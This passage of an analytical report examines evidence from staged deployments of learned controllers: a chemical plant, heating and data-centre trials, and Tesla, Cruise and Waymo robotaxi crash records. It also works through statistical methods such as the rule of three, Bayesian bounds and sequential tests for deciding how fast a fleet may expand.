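The companies had defined success as at least 30 days entirely under the policy's control, completed before a scheduled maintenance shutdown. This target is easy to check, but it could discourage operators from stopping a policy that worries them, because a single takeover would count as failure. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone delayed a necessary stop, but a target that allowed justified takeovers and recorded them would be safer.

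The policy resumed control after the shutdown and ran the column for most of the next year. Yokogawa (2023) announced in March that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the policy. The companies report no problems over the period, even though the outside temperature varied by about 40°C, and 40% lower steam use than under manual control. The steam figure compares one column before and after the change, so it is weaker evidence than a trial with alternating days.

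The accounts differ on what happened at the shutdown. The 2023 announcement says the same control model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant, and presents this as evidence of robustness. The later customer story says a new, more stable version started in April 2022. Both could be true if the announcement refers to other maintenance work. But if the team replaced the model at the first shutdown, the year of operation is not evidence that the original policy could work in a modified plant.

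### A cold house and a data centre

More recent trials are still small. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) used a learned policy to control the heating in an occupied house in Indiana for a month. They count only 43 days of earlier peer-reviewed field tests of reinforcement learning in homes.

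The policy first learned to imitate the old controller from about a month of data. After taking control, it updated itself every two hours on the first day and once a day after that. At first it kept the house quite cold, and on the second day an occupant reported discomfort. The weight the policy gave to the target temperature started near zero and rose quickly once the policy took control.

As in the chiller plant, the old log contained little variation, with the thermostat mostly left at one setting. This probably made it harder to learn how the house responds to heating. A parallel run might have caught the problem, because proposed settings well below the occupants' 20°C would have stood out in the record.

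Two more discomfort reports came mid-trial, both when the house was at the 18°C the occupants had chosen for that time. Most of the model's parameters were still changing at the end of the month. One had drifted so far that the model implied sunshine cooled the house.

After adjusting for the weather, Mulayim and colleagues estimate that the policy used 20.9% less energy than the old controller, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 38%. But the house was also colder under the policy, averaging 18.3°C compared with 19.9°C. Adjusting for indoor temperature as well reduced the estimated saving to 8.0%, so much of the apparent improvement came from providing less heat.

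The comparison has other weaknesses. Its data for the old controller came from a winter two years earlier, and it covers only 23 days of the trial because the researchers excluded days with communication faults or less than 20 hours of operation. Excluding those days is reasonable for estimating energy use, but a study of early failures would need them.

A second controller in the same house used model predictive control, with a model that engineers fitted beforehand and left unchanged during the trial. It saved 18.1%, or 11.3% after the adjustment for indoor temperature, and kept the house acceptably comfortable. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that the predictive controller's software would take about five days to set up in another house, compared with two for the learning policy, which performed worse at the start of this trial.

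*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan et al., 2025) reports a larger trial, in which a policy trained on logged data controlled air-cooling units in a working data centre for more than 2,000 hours in total. The paper reports energy savings of 14% to 21% and no violations of safety or operating limits. This is a good result for a policy trained offline, but zero violations in 2,000 hours are compatible with a true rate of about one a month.

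### Weak comparisons and missing failures

Few learned building controllers reach a live trial. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier review by Wang and Hong, in which only 11% of the reinforcement learning studies had applied their controller in a real building.

Savings in trials depend heavily on how good the old controller was. *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (2026) warns that the controllers used for comparison are often weak. In one of its simulated cases, two common rules for adjusting a setpoint used more energy than leaving the setpoint alone. A policy could therefore beat either rule and still use more energy than a fixed setpoint.

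The size of a trial can also distort its result, according to *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026). One possible cause is heat leaking between parts of the building. If a policy keeps one floor cooler in winter, the neighbouring floors lose heat to it and need more heating, which a meter on the trial floor would not record.

The evidence from Google varies in quality. Google reported a 40% cut in cooling energy from its 2016 advisory system. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that Lazic and colleagues later criticised the claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. Lazic and colleagues documented a smaller gain from model predictive control at Google's data centres, a 17.9% cut in cooling costs.

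The Google, Trane and Yokogawa results all come from the companies themselves, and each company had a product or a reputation to promote. Failed trials are seldom published, because plant operators have little reason to announce them and suppliers have even less. These deployments therefore show that a staged handover can work, but not how often one fails.

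## What driverless taxi launches show

Driverless taxis leave a fuller public record of failures than cooling plants do, because a US federal order requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. But the record is only indirect evidence about learned policies, because the software in these cars combines trained networks with hand-written rules, and remote staff help when a car gets stuck. Companies train the networks largely on recorded driving and in simulation. Tesla relies heavily on learning, and its *Form 8-K* (2026) describes the driving software as an "end-to-end" model trained on data from customers' cars and the company's own taxis.

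A crash can result from a network's error, a badly chosen rule, a remote operator or another driver. The crash reports leave out what the company's offline tests had predicted, so they can't show how far live driving fell short of those predictions. They still give some idea of how often things went wrong after a launch, and whether that changed when companies removed supervisors, added cars or opened new roads.

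### Tesla's first eight months in Austin

Tesla launched its taxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each carrying a human safety monitor. According to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026), over about eight months the company reported 14 crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator.

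Many of the crashes were minor. The five in December and January included two in which cars backed into objects at 1 and 2 mph, but also one in which a car hit a fixed object at 17 mph. Earlier crashes involved a cyclist and an animal. First reports can understate the harm. Fortune (2026) describes a July 2025 collision at 2 mph that Tesla first reported as causing property damage and later as sending someone to hospital.

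Grzelewski (2026), in *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole*, cites an outside estimate of roughly 800,000 miles for the same period, or one crash per 57,000 miles. With so few crashes, chance could have moved that figure a long way. If crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, the probability of k crashes when the expected number is m follows the Poisson distribution:

$$P(k\mid m)=\frac{e^{-m}\,m^{k}}{k!}.$$

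If 7.65 crashes were expected, 14 or more would happen only 2.5% of the time. If 23.5 were expected, 14 or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. Dividing 800,000 miles by these two expected numbers gives a 95% range of about 34,000 to 105,000 miles per crash.

That range accounts only for chance, but the mileage is also uncertain. Estimates for the distance to November 2025 run from 500,000 to 700,000 miles. Tesla's filing charts cumulative paid miles but doesn't label the values along the line, and 700,000 is only the highest label on the axis. Electrek's *Tesla's own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* estimates about 500,000 from the chart. Tesla put the total at more than 600,000 when it announced the results in January.

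Later figures support the lower reading. Electrek's *Tesla says 'Robotaxi' is expanding* (2026) reports just over 2.4 million paid miles by the end of June 2026, including roughly 900,000 in each of the year's first two quarters. That leaves about 600,000 at the end of December, so the figure of 700,000 by November is too high. At an average of 10,000 miles a day, the service would have reached 800,000 around 20 January, which makes the outside estimate reasonable for the period of the 14 crashes.

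Paid miles are a poor measure of exposure. They leave out driving between passengers, when cars can also crash, which makes the crash rate look too high. But the total also seems to include Tesla's San Francisco Bay Area service, which has a driver at the wheel. All 14 crashes happened in Austin, so including the Bay Area miles would make the rate look too low. Tesla's filings don't split the miles by city, so nobody outside the company can tell which error is larger.

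### After the monitors left

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin without a safety monitor on 22 January 2026, at first in "a few" cars, as Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) reported. By July it had extended these rides to Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, according to Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026).

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, by the analyst Motorhead (2026), counts 43 taxi crashes in NHTSA's data up to September 2026, 19 with monitors on board and 24 without. The driverless crashes began in May, with three a month through July, nine in August and six in September. Those 24 crashes happened over nearly 2 million driverless miles, a rate of one per 83,000 miles, with a 95% range of 56,000 to 130,000.

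In July, Tesla's head of AI software told investors that the service had driven 380,000 driverless miles with "zero notable incidents". According to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*, he also said that any reported incidents involved others hitting stationary Teslas. "Notable" has no fixed meaning, so the claim is hard to check against Motorhead's count of three crashes in May and three in June. EVWire (2026) reported none for June. Late filings may explain the difference and are a good reason to distrust any count for the latest month.

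Five of the 43 crashes happened while a remote operator was driving, three of them after the monitors began to leave. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue before the operator took control. These crashes are weak evidence of how well the policy drives, but they count against the service as a whole, which depends on remote drivers when the policy cannot continue. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, points out that every takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision. The reports cover only crashes, so the number of takeovers that went well is unknown.

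#### Did the crash rate fall?

Two mileage figures allow a rough test. Electrek reported in autumn 2025 that the taxis had covered 250,000 miles, and driverless miles grew eightfold during the third quarter of 2026, according to the Chinese-language report *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026). The driverless total at the end of June was therefore also about 250,000 miles. The table leaves out five later crashes involving taxis with monitors because there is no usable mileage for them.

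| Phase | Miles | Crashes | Miles per crash | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors, to October 2025 | 250,000 | 8 | 31,000 | 16,000–72,000 |
| With monitors, to January 2026 | 550,000 | 6 | 92,000 | 42,000–250,000 |
| Driverless, to June 2026 | 250,000 | 6 | 42,000 | 19,000–114,000 |
| Driverless, July to September 2026 | 1,750,000 | 18 | 97,000 | 62,000–164,000 |

In both phases, the crash rate over the first 250,000 miles was more than twice the later rate. If the true rate had been constant, a split as uneven as the one observed would occur by chance about 4% of the time for the first phase and about 7% for the second. In these figures, driverless miles grew sevenfold from one row to the next while crashes tripled, although Motorhead argues that taxi crashes rose faster than miles.

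The evidence of improvement is still weak. If the October crash came after the 250,000-mile mark, the 4% becomes 11%. The first row seems to use miles driven in Austin, while the second uses paid miles that probably include the Bay Area. That difference alone would make the later rate look lower. A reader commenting on Electrek's September report suspected that Tesla had started adding test miles to the driverless total, which would have the same effect.

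Late reports also make the most recent period look safer than it was. Electrek knew of four crashes when it first calculated a rate at 250,000 miles, but its later list has eight up to the end of October. Crashes were also unevenly spread over the monitored phase. Electrek saw signs of improvement after only one crash in October and one in November, but five more occurred by the end of January.

### The Cybercab's first two months

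Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, its purpose-built taxis, on 3 September 2026, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The cars have no steering wheel or pedals, and NHTSA opened an audit the same day into how Tesla had certified them as meeting federal safety standards.

By mid-November, NHTSA's data contained eight Cybercab crashes. Four happened in the driverless service, all in Austin. The other four involved cars with manual controls and a human supervisor, in Austin, Philadelphia, Tampa and Lehi, Utah. Dividing all eight crashes by the taxi service's mileage would mix two kinds of driving, and Tesla has published no mileage for either.

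Webtekno's Turkish report *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* says that none of the driverless crashes happened at more than about 5 mph. The supervised cars had one collision at 11 mph in Lehi and another at 53 mph. The low speeds may reflect careful driving or the places where taxis pick people up. Some of the crashes weren't the Cybercab's fault, including one in which a car was hit from behind in traffic.

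Accounts of the injuries conflict. Webtekno says both injury crashes happened at higher speeds in tests with a driver. Loynds describes a 5 mph crash in Austin that caused a minor injury needing hospital treatment. Motorhead lists a driverless crash in September that sent someone to hospital. If that car was a Cybercab, this fits Loynds's account better than Webtekno's.

### The dispute over human crash rates

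Tesla's crash rate looks roughly four or nine times worse than that of human drivers, depending on which human crashes are counted. Electrek calculated that Tesla had one crash every 55,000 miles up to November 2025, while people have one police-reported crash about every 500,000 miles, a ninefold difference. It also estimated that people crash every 200,000 miles if unreported crashes are included, which makes the difference less than fourfold. TechRadar's *Tesla hails the arrival of its first Cybercab* (2026) cites one minor collision every 229,000 miles and one major collision every 699,000 for human drivers. A Tesla rate of one crash every 57,000 miles is four times worse than the minor-collision figure.

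None of these baselines covers the same events as the taxi reports. Companies have to report even very gentle contacts, such as touching a pole at 1 mph, which few people would report to the police. The first 17 crashes of Tesla's taxis happened at an average of 5.9 mph, and EVWire attributes many of them to other drivers. Austin's streets also differ from the mix of city streets and motorways in a national average.

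Alphabet's Waymo runs the largest driverless taxi service in the US. How its safety compares with that of human drivers depends on which crashes are counted. In autumn 2025, Electrek found 1,267 crashes involving Waymo cars in the federal data, against more than 125 million driverless miles. That is about one per 98,600 miles, more than twice the rate TechRadar uses as a baseline for minor collisions by human drivers. Yet Waymo calculates that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Both comparisons could be right if most of the crashes in the federal data were bumps that people wouldn't report.

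The safety monitors bias the comparison in the other direction. A monitored taxi's crash rate reflects both the policy and the monitor, so it can make the policy look safer than it is. Electrek notes that nobody outside Tesla knows how many crashes the monitors prevented.

Tesla's claims to be safer than human drivers have similar problems, though they concern the driver-assistance software in customers' cars, not the taxis. In a letter to NHTSA, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Senators Markey and Blumenthal object that Tesla compared Tesla crashes in which airbags deployed with human crashes in which a car needed towing, a broader category. Tesla also compared its new cars with a much older national fleet. It counted a crash only if the software was active within the last five seconds, whereas NHTSA uses 30, so Tesla's count would omit a crash in which the driver took over six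 seconds before impact.

Missing information makes the dispute hard to settle. NHTSA doesn't require companies to report miles, so readers can't calculate a crash rate from its data. Tesla also blacked out the descriptions in its early taxi reports, while Waymo published its own. When a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, the company disclosed that the child had run out from behind an SUV and that the car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph. Those details let readers judge whether a human driver might have done better.

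David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted by Grzelewski, concludes that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. That seems right for crashes overall. Waymo's advantage on injuries is harder to attribute to an error in the human baseline, which would have to be more than five times too high to cancel an 82% reduction. Tesla's apparent disadvantage would disappear if the human baseline left out three out of four minor bumps, which is easy to believe.

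### Cruise in 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had been carrying paying passengers without a driver in parts of San Francisco at night since mid-2022. On 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise charge for driverless rides across the city at any hour. Waymo won similar permission the same day.

A week later, on 17 August, a Cruise taxi with a passenger collided with a fire engine on an emergency call. The next day, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits to operate driverless cars, asked Cruise to halve its fleet. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. The cars were already on those streets before the vote, and the new permission can't have changed the amount of driving very much in one week, so the timing is weak evidence that the vote led to the collision.

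The more serious crash came on 2 October. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 mph. An engineering review for the company found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The taxi was supposed to pull out of traffic after a side impact, which would have been sensible if the classification had been correct.

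On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars weren't safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, the video Cruise showed officials on 3 October ended with the first stop. Officials learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting. Cruise said it had shown them everything. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the full video, that connection problems may have interrupted it, and that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud.

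Cruise's first reports to NHTSA on the October crash left out the dragging, and the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024. Two months later, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Crash counts depend on companies' own reports, so an omission like this affects the safety evidence. The crash would have been counted either way, but the data would have understated how serious it was.

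When Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars that November, it estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven about 5 million driverless miles by then, and the estimated rates imply a 5% to 39% chance of such a crash over that distance. The flaw could easily have gone undetected through the launch and a much larger expansion.

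### Waymo's crash record and its freeway problem

Waymo bases its claims on far more driving. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) gives the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Besides the 82% reduction in injury crashes, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

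Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautions that Waymo's software and cars keep changing, so a record built up over years may not describe the current version. Averages over many miles can also hide problems in new conditions. Passengers in California could not take freeway trips until November 2025, so most of the record must come from other roads. A problem specific to freeways could be serious and still barely affect the average.

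By August 2026, Waymo was operating or preparing to operate in 15 US cities, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that the company's cars kept meeting situations they had no script to handle. Federal regulators were investigating cars that had illegally passed stopped school buses. The senators' letter cites a news report that five Waymo cars had blocked emergency crews during a shooting. Most such incidents involve no collision, so they don't appear in crash statistics. Similarly, in Peng and colleagues' robot experiments, the simulator predicted success well but missed most of the safety violations.

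#### What led to the withdrawal from freeways

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo on a San Francisco highway tried to get around police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. The construction incident seems to have mattered more to California's DMV, although video of the police incident spread widely. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) quotes the DMV's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety", which the agency based on "recurring incursions" into zones where people and equipment were at work.

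The word "recurring" refers to similar incidents on 18 May, which had led to a first restriction. Waymo stopped its freeway rides nationwide, made changes and brought the rides back gradually from late July. On 11 November, after the new incursions, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways until the company could show that its corrections worked.

California's order to halt Waymo's freeway rides applied only within the state, and Waymo voluntarily extended the pause to its other markets. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) therefore overstates the order in its headline. Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five of the areas it served, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026): the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. During the pause, the company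 continued taxi rides on ordinary streets and freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel.

Waymo said that the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. Its crash figures could be accurate and the DMV's concern still justified, because a car that enters a closed lane breaks a limit meant to protect workers even if it hits no one.

The three cars in one closure also show a problem with the Poisson calculation, which assumes that events are independent. Cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place. Counting this as three events would make the problem look more widespread than it was, but counting it as one would understate how many cars a single software flaw can endanger.

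Waymo's return in July was the start of a second deployment, with changed software and a known failure to test for. Incursions still happened after the changes, but it isn't possible to say whether they became less frequent, because Waymo hasn't published its freeway miles between July and November.

### Launch, loss of supervision or expansion

Tesla's record is some evidence that risk is highest just after a launch, since the crash rate was higher in the first 250,000 miles both with and without monitors. But the problems with the mileage data all bias the comparison toward that result. The most serious known failures at Cruise and on Waymo's freeways also came long after launch. Cruise's pedestrian crash happened more than a year after the company began charging for driverless rides, and Waymo's May incidents came half a year after it opened California's freeways to passengers.

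Tesla's crash rate did not visibly jump after it removed the monitors. The service had one crash per 57,000 miles in its first eight months and one per 83,000 driverless miles afterwards, with ranges that overlap widely. This doesn't show that the monitors made no difference, because Tesla had months of extra data and newer software by then, and it began with a few cars. The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* adds that service in its newer cities was often limited to outlying areas, which may be easier to drive in. A fair test would run the same software on the same streets at the same hours, with and without a monitor, and record how often the monitors stepped in.

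A company can expand by adding cars or by opening new types of road. Putting more cars on the same streets leads to more crashes even if each mile is as safe as before, so Tesla's nine driverless crashes in August don't by themselves show that its cars got worse. Opening a new type of road exposes the policy to situations that may be missing from its record. Waymo's construction-zone incursions are the clearest example among the three companies. Even in that case, the public evidence can't show whether freeways were riskier per mile than city streets, only that driving on them revealed a failure that millions of earlier miles hadn't fixed.

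Tesla made several changes too close together to separate their effects. Between July and September 2026, it opened service in three Florida cities, introduced the Cybercab and drove seven times as many driverless miles as in all previous months combined. Each change could have affected the number of crashes in those months, which was 18. Reliably detecting even a doubling of the crash rate between two periods of equal mileage takes about 70 crashes in total, and Tesla's taxis had 43 over the whole period from July 2025.

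Separate figures for each city, road type and level of supervision would help more than another national total. The two senators have asked NHTSA to require companies to report miles, fleet size, road type and incidents that don't involve a crash, such as blocking emergency vehicles. Their list doesn't include the software version, so Reimer's objection to Waymo's 270 million miles would remain even if companies reported everything on it.

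## How much live evidence each expansion needs

Before a company adds cars, removes safety drivers or opens new roads, it must decide whether its record so far is good enough. A confidence bound can serve as a gate between stages, as it can for launches based on logged data. The simplest gate is a set distance driven without a crash.

### The rule of three

If crashes happen independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

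$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad\lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have not yet seen a given complication. After 300 operations without the complication, its true risk could still be as high as 1%.

Suppose a taxi company wants to show that its cars crash no more than once per 500,000 miles, roughly the rate of police-reported crashes for human drivers. It needs 3 × 500,000 = 1.5 million miles without a crash. Twelve cars driving 150 miles a day each would take 833 days, while 1,000 cars would take 10 days.

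A good fleet can easily fail this gate. If its true rate is one crash per million miles, half the benchmark rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 1.5 million miles without a crash. Allowing one or two crashes makes a good fleet more likely to pass, but the gate then requires more miles. A fleet that only just matches the benchmark has a 5% chance of passing each gate in the table.

| Crashes allowed | Miles needed | Days for 12 cars | Chance of passing if twice as safe | Chance of passing if ten times as safe |
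|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 million | 833 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 2.4 million | 1,318 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 3.1 million | 1,749 | 39% | 97% |

A small stage is therefore safe partly because it produces little evidence. Using more cars to reach 1.5 million miles sooner doesn't change the expected number of crashes over that distance, but it leaves less time to react. If the true rate is one crash per 50,000 miles, 12 cars crash about once a month and 1,000 cars crash about three times a day. If the company takes a week after the first crash to find the fault and stop the fleet, the small fleet will probably have no more crashes in that time, while the large one will have about 21.

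### Hundreds of millions of miles

Deaths are so rare that the required distances are enormous. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated them in *Driving to Safety* for the 2013 US rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
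| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

All three rows use 95% confidence. The last also requires an 80% chance that the test detects the improvement. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion.

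Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't demonstrate safety before a launch, at least for deaths and injuries. They recommend other forms of testing, pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence arrives. Fleets have since grown far beyond a hundred cars, and Waymo's cars had covered 270 million driverless miles by June 2026, close to the smallest mileage given for deaths. But Waymo covered those miles after its launch, with many versions of its cars and software.

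### Building confidence from past safe operation

Aviation has a similar problem. Flight tests before certification may provide only about a thousand flights, while Airbus A320s had made more than 62 million by the time *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) appeared. The paper argues that regulators initially need confidence in perhaps six months of flights by a small number of aircraft, rather than in an aircraft's whole service life. If those months pass without a failure, they support confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet.

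In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) turn this idea into a method for autonomous vehicles. They ask how likely the next stretch of operation is to pass without a mishap, which can mean any crash or only a serious one.

The method starts with a prior probability P that the driving system has no fault capable of causing a mishap. P has to come from evidence such as development practices, simulation and track tests. If the system has a fault, nobody knows how often it would cause a mishap, so the method assumes the rate that gives the worst forecast.

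Let x be the chance that a faulty system would have got through all its past operation without a mishap. If the next stretch is k times as long as the past, Bayes' rule gives

$$\Pr(\text{mishap in the next stretch})\;\le\;\max_{0\le x\le 1}\frac{(1-P)\,x\,(1-x^{k})}{P+(1-P)\,x}.$$

After a clean record, the chance of failure in the next stretch is the chance that the system is faulty, got through the past and then fails, divided by the chance of a clean record so far. This is highest for a moderately faulty system, because a very faulty one would probably have failed already and a slightly faulty one will probably survive the next stretch too. If the prior probability that the system is fault-free is P = 0.92 and the next stretch is k = 5 times as long as the past one, the worst case is a faulty system whose chance x of getting through the past was about 0.69. The chance of failure is then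 at most 4.8%, so a clean record of 100,000 miles supports 95% confidence that the next 500,000 will also be free of failures.

The rule of three supports a much weaker claim. After 100,000 miles without a crash, it can only rule out rates above one crash per 33,000 miles, and at that rate the next 500,000 miles would bring about 15 crashes. The difference comes entirely from the prior. This table from Bishop and colleagues lists the prior probability needed for a given confidence in the next stretch of driving.

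| Next stretch, as a multiple of the past | For 90% confidence | For 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

If the next stretch of operation is a hundred times as long as the past one, a clean record adds almost nothing, and the prior has to be about as high as the confidence wanted. If the next stretch is no longer than the past one, a clean record raises confidence from 82% to 95%. This is a good argument for expanding in small multiples of past operation.

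#### Setting the pace of expansion

An operator can use the bound to decide how fast a fleet may grow. In one example from Bishop and colleagues, five vehicles for a restricted site, such as a mine, run for two years without a mishap. With k = 5, their 120 vehicle-months support another 600. Five vehicles would take ten years to use up that allowance. If ten more vehicles join every month, it lasts about ten months, although further safe operation extends it. Adding three vehicles a month for the first year, and ten a month after that, keeps the allowance from falling below 15.4 months.

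For taxis on public roads, they don't expect anyone to have much confidence that the system is free of faults, so they replace "no fault" with "a very low accident rate" in the early stages. Suppose a company is 80% confident that its cars have at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and it wants a 90% chance of no accident in each stage. Then k = 3, meaning each stage can include up to three times as much driving as the cars have already completed safely. One car can run for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine for a month. Those 13 vehicle-months of safe driving support another 39, or 4.3 months for the nine cars. If each car drives 10,000 km a month, the approximation is good for about the first 100 vehicle-months.

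The total risk over any number of stages can't exceed 1 − P, because a system without faults never has a mishap. A 10% risk per stage therefore doesn't add up to near-certainty over many stages. In the taxi example the ceiling is 20%, plus a small amount for the accident rate that even a good system has. Starting small limits how many further accidents happen before the company can respond to the first, but it doesn't lower this ceiling.

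The weak point is the prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses a related method to cut Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to 69 million. The shorter distance requires 90% confidence before testing that the cars' death rate is a hundredth of the target, or about one death per 10 billion miles. No earlier road test could have established that. In an example with 43 deaths, the same method requires more miles than Kalra and Paddock's.

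A single mishap also removes all the confidence built up with the Bishop method. That is reasonable for a serious accident in the first 100,000 km, but taxi fleets have minor bumps far too often for the method to work if those count as mishaps. It could still work if only serious injuries counted, but that would leave out most of the crash record.

### Checking a release continuously

Software companies often run a canary test, in which they release a new version to a small share of users first and compare it with the current version in a similar group. Engineers want to check the results constantly so that they can withdraw a bad version quickly, but repeated checks with an ordinary statistical test make false alarms more likely. If the two versions are identical and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten evenly spaced checks have about a 19% chance of raising at least one false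 alarm.

A sequential test avoids this by keeping a running score that stays valid however often anyone looks. Suppose the two groups are the same size and engineers want to detect a doubling of the error rate. If the versions are equally good, the next error is equally likely to come from either group. If the new version is twice as bad, it causes two-thirds of the errors. The score starts at 1 and changes with each error:

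$$M\leftarrow M\times\begin{cases}\dfrac{2/3}{1/2}=\dfrac43 & \text{if the new version caused it,}\\[2ex]\dfrac{1/3}{1/2}=\dfrac23 & \text{if the old version caused it.}\end{cases}$$

If the versions are equally good, the two multipliers average 1, so M behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. Engineers can therefore check M after every error, withdraw the new version if M reaches 20, and still have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole release.

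*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes tests of this type that Netflix uses. The tests can compare whole distributions as well as counts. This matters for measurements such as the delay before a video starts, because a new version might leave the average unchanged but make the slowest starts much slower.

But constant checking doesn't reduce the need for data. If the new version is twice as bad, M reaches 20 after about 53 errors on average. A streaming service may have that many within minutes, whereas Tesla's taxis had 43 crashes in more than a year. For taxis, a sequential test would be more useful if it counted more common events, such as hard braking or requests for remote help, provided these are related to crashes.

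### What spoils the count

*Certified Control* (2021) takes the strict view that any change to the code invalidates the statistics from earlier miles. Under that rule, a 12-car fleet that gets a new software version every six weeks never has more than 75,600 miles of evidence for the current version. Even with no crashes, that is only enough to rule out rates above one crash per 25,000 miles.

Discarding all the old miles is probably too strict, since most updates change only part of the system. Bishop and colleagues would count them if the company could show convincingly that an update doesn't reduce safety. But this is hard to show for learned policies, because retraining to fix one fault can create another.

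A large amount of old evidence may also add little confidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works through an example in which a vehicle moves to a new operating area that is probably easier. After 200 scenarios without a failure in the new area, confidence in the vehicle's safety is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old area raises it only to 89.9%, and more would barely help. The gain is limited because the new area might still be worse than the old one.

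Companies can also restart the mile count after each crash, blaming the crash on a fault they have now fixed. A fleet that only just matches the benchmark has a 5% chance of passing the 1.5-million-mile gate on each attempt. If the fixes make no difference, it has an even chance of passing within 14 attempts, or about 6.7 million miles. A gate therefore needs a limit on attempts, set in advance.

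Crash counts from supervised driving leave out the crashes that safety drivers prevented. Kalra and Paddock report that developers usually correct for this by studying each takeover to work out what the car would have done on its own. If safety drivers took over 30 times in 1.5 million crash-free miles, and the analysis concludes that three of those takeovers prevented crashes, the record supports only the claim that the car would crash at most once per 190,000 miles. The correction depends on simulating how other drivers would have reacted.

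Easy routes have a similar effect. Suppose 95% of the 1.5 million crash-free miles were on quiet streets and 5% at busy junctions. The 75,000 junction miles can only rule out rates above one crash per 25,000 miles there. If junctions make up a third of the driving after the expansion, the overall bound weakens from one crash per 500,000 miles to one per 75,000. A gate should therefore set a minimum distance for each important condition as well as a total.

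Minor crashes are also a poor guide to rare severe ones. In the 2013 figures, human drivers had one death for every 174 reported crashes, but an automated car can have a very different ratio. It might bump into kerbs and poles more often while speeding less. It might also have a rare flaw like Cruise's, which could make a survivable collision much worse. The early Google cars had 11 crashes in 1.3 million miles. According to Kalra and Paddock, this was enough to suggest that the cars might have fewer crashes with only property damage, but there were too few miles to compare injuries or deaths.

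### Permit stages in California and Texas

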